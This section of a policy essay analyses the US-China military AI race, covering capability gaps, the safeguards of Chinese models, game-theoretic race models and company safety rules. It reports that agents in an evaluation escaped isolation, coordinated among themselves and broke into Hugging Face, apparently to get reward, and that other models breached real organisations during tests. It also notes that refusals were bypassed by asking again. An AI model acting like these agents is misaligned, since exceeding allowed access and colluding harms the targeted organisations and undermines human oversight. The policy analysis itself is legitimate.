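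## Who is behind in military AI, and how careful each side is

Applying the race models to the United States and China requires knowing which country is behind in a given weapon, how dangerous that country's systems are, and how much it fears defeat. Most published measurements cover civilian AI, where several organisations regularly compare American and Chinese models.

### The gap in civilian AI

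Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. In May 2026, Epoch AI also compared *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which are available only through their developers. The best open models on its list were Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this comparison only roughly matches one between China and the United States.

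The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger Chinese model from June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute looked only at skill in cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of the same kind.

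| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
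| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Researchers at Stanford University, however, consider the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

How far GLM-5.2 trails OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends on the test. On a well-known public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78 percent. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models?* likewise suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI's choice of tests greatly affects its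 results, and that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models without the coding tools the models were trained to use.

Armstrong and colleagues measure the gap in the race models against what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, so even an exact lead in months would not be enough to calculate it. If full precautions would delay a system by one year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and at an enmity of 0.6 the leader can sustain a safety of 0.83. If they would delay it by two years, the same lead is a gap of 0.25, and at the same enmity the leader can sustain a safety of only 0.42. Nobody knows how long full precautions would delay today's most advanced models.

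### From chatbots to drone swarms

A drone swarm depends on many things these tests leave out. Its software has to run on small onboard computers and cope with jammed radio links, and manufacturers have to build the drones in large numbers. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China could lead in swarms while trailing in chatbots.

The war in Ukraine shows that a country's military use of AI is only loosely connected to the strength of its AI companies. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has a company among the leading AI developers, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that both have deployed drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

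Of the abilities that the civilian tests measure, cyberattack is the closest to a weapon. AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model released less than seven months earlier. But nobody was defending the network, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability.

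Ordinary coding skill does not reliably carry over even to cyberattack. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one kind of coding test, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). AISI and CAISI then asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, while the best comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible explanation, which is distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

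For drone swarms, then, outsiders know neither the size of the gap nor its direction.

### Safeguards in China and accidents in America

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known methods for hijacking an AI agent all failed against it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint test, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

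The leading American developers have stronger safeguards against misuse, but they also had alarming accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigation as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the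 Anadolu Agency reported.

This evidence doesn't show which country is more careful. The tests of Chinese models measure how easily users can misuse them, while the American accidents happened when developers failed to contain their own systems. The accidents are also public because the companies disclosed them, and a Chinese developer might have kept a similar one quiet.

The accidents raise a doubt about the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which it is mainly the laggard that has to work at the limit of its knowledge. American AI companies are ahead of China, but they also work at that limit because they mostly compete with the best systems they have.

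### A gamble, a shortage of money or a business model

Weak safeguards at a trailing developer may look like gambling for resurrection, but there are duller explanations.

One possible reason for Chinese companies' weaker safeguards is that they have less money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States last year and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, had a revenue of $105 million in 2025 and presumably can't pay for as much testing as its American rivals. If money is the problem, safeguards should improve as Chinese companies grow. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking might be an early sign of this, since CAISI reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in 2025, but Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies.

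The decision to publish a model's weights probably explains more. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users. It can't do any of this when people run published weights on their own computers, and those users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. American open-weight models have the same weakness. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed American models, so its results don't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of having open weights.

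Chinese developers may also have different priorities, but they don't obviously lack interest in safety. China overtook the United States in 2025 in Stanford's count of papers on responsible AI, which includes work on alignment and interpretability. It had trailed by 322 papers to 788 the year before, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*. The count is limited evidence of caution, though, because publishing papers is much easier than delaying a product.

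Evidence of a gamble by a trailing company might show that it cut its tests short after a rival's release and returned to its usual schedule once it had caught up.

The explanation affects what help would achieve. A developer short of money would probably use free test methods. Better refusal training would do little for an open-weight model. A developer that is gambling might use the help to release its next model sooner.

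### Company rules that depend on rivals

Two of the leading American companies have safety policies that take their rivals into account. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can be more careful when its lead is large.

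Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements.

GLM-5.2 may already meet OpenAI's condition. AISI found it about as good at short cyber tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as high-risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. But Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the condition may change.

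Safety help for the trailing side would affect OpenAI and Anthropic differently. If it gave that side comparable safeguards, OpenAI would lose its justification for relaxing its own. The same help could also spill over into capabilities and narrow the gap, which would make Anthropic less likely to have the lead that its policy requires for a pause.

### What the two militaries say about speed

The American defence department argues for speed more bluntly than the companies do. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into various military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The one-step test makes the same comparison, but Hegseth's statement does not quantify either risk. The United States leads in civilian AI, so the trailing side is not the only one willing to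 accept danger.

Chinese military thinking is harder to observe. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. He found defence experts who believed that technical problems, including a shortage of good military data, could prevent China from benefiting fully from military AI. An army that shared these doubts would have a reason to delay deployment. But experts who write for journals do not decide what the army deploys, and a government may overrule them in a crisis.

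### Is there a race to win?

Some argue that the first country to build AI smarter than people will dominate the world, perhaps permanently. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes the milder claim that the AI race will shape the balance of power for decades.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. They say a leader can't keep its discoveries to itself and often helps its rivals just by showing that something is possible. OpenAI did not explain its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how. Drone swarms fall between these cases, because rivals may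 get the software but would still need the factories.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, the trailing side has better prospects from waiting, so it has less reason to gamble. The leader also gains less by pre-empting it.

James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This should keep enmity well below 1, since the loser would survive as an independent state. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe. A laggard that wrongly expects total defeat may gamble anyway.

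Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, accept that the stakes may be enormous but conclude that close rivals should call a truce, because neither can expect to win as a country with a long lead could, and each has to take seriously the possibility of being dominated forever. They propose a laboratory that the United States and China would run together. Close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but this is compatible with Goldstein and Salib's position because the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop.

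The contributors to the 2025 collection also disagree about pace. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Rendall and colleagues doubt that both countries are in the same race, since they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

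### A RAND model without a laggard

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the rivalry to one choice. Two identical countries each pick a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Developing AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Each country then does best by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

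$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

Safety research can backfire in this model. Suppose *x* is 0.25 and *A* − *B* is 8, so the left-hand side is 2. At a cost of 3, both countries can hold back. If safety research cuts the cost to 1.5, both accelerate, and each bears a cost of 1.5 when it could have borne none.

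Because neither country starts behind, the model can't show what a laggard would do. A small change, which is not in the RAND report, adds a laggard. Suppose *A* − *B* is 10, *c* is 1.5, and the leader comes first 80 percent of the time if both countries make the same choice. By accelerating alone, the laggard raises its chance from 20 to 40 percent. That gain is worth 2, which is more than *c*, so it accelerates. The leader could raise its chance only from 80 to 90 percent, which is worth 1, so it would not accelerate if the laggard held back. But once the laggard has accelerated, both sides already bear all of *c*, and the leader loses nothing more by accelerating too. The odds then return to where they started, but the race is more dangerous.

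### Enmity and the new dialogue

Public statements suggest considerable enmity, at least on the American side. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But politicians also use such language to argue for less regulation at home, so it would be foolish to estimate *e* from it.

But the two governments are talking. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters and Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

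Incident reporting is a kind of safety help with little capability spillover, and it does not commit either side to sharing test methods. If the reporting channel extends to military systems, one government could use it to tell the other that a swarm had malfunctioned and was not attacking on purpose. The other government would have to believe the message, so the channel needs to be in routine use before a crisis.

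### What a donor would be guessing

The table sets out what each input would mean for a donor who wants to reduce the risk of disaster from drone swarms.

| Input | What outsiders know | Effect on the choice of recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in civilian AI | China is behind, by about four to eight months on most recent estimates | Small, unless the same models control the swarms |
| Gap in drone swarms | Neither size nor direction | Could swap the leader and the laggard |
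| Whether the laggard would deploy without help | Very little | Help is safer for a laggard that is already deploying than for one that is waiting |
| Enmity | Hostile rhetoric and some talks | High enmity makes a gamble more likely, so it strengthens the case for helping a capable laggard |
| Safety-performance tradeoff | No measurements for weapons | A steep tradeoff favours the leader if the help is computing power |
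| Leader's reaction to a smaller gap | Written rules at two companies, and a general preference for speed in the US military | A leader that would hurry is a reason to avoid methods with much spillover |

Military exercises, export brochures and wreckage from other countries' wars can show whether a state has fielded a drone swarm and roughly what the swarm does. It is harder to learn how much danger the state's government would accept to avoid losing, because these sources don't show it and the government itself may not know until it has to decide.
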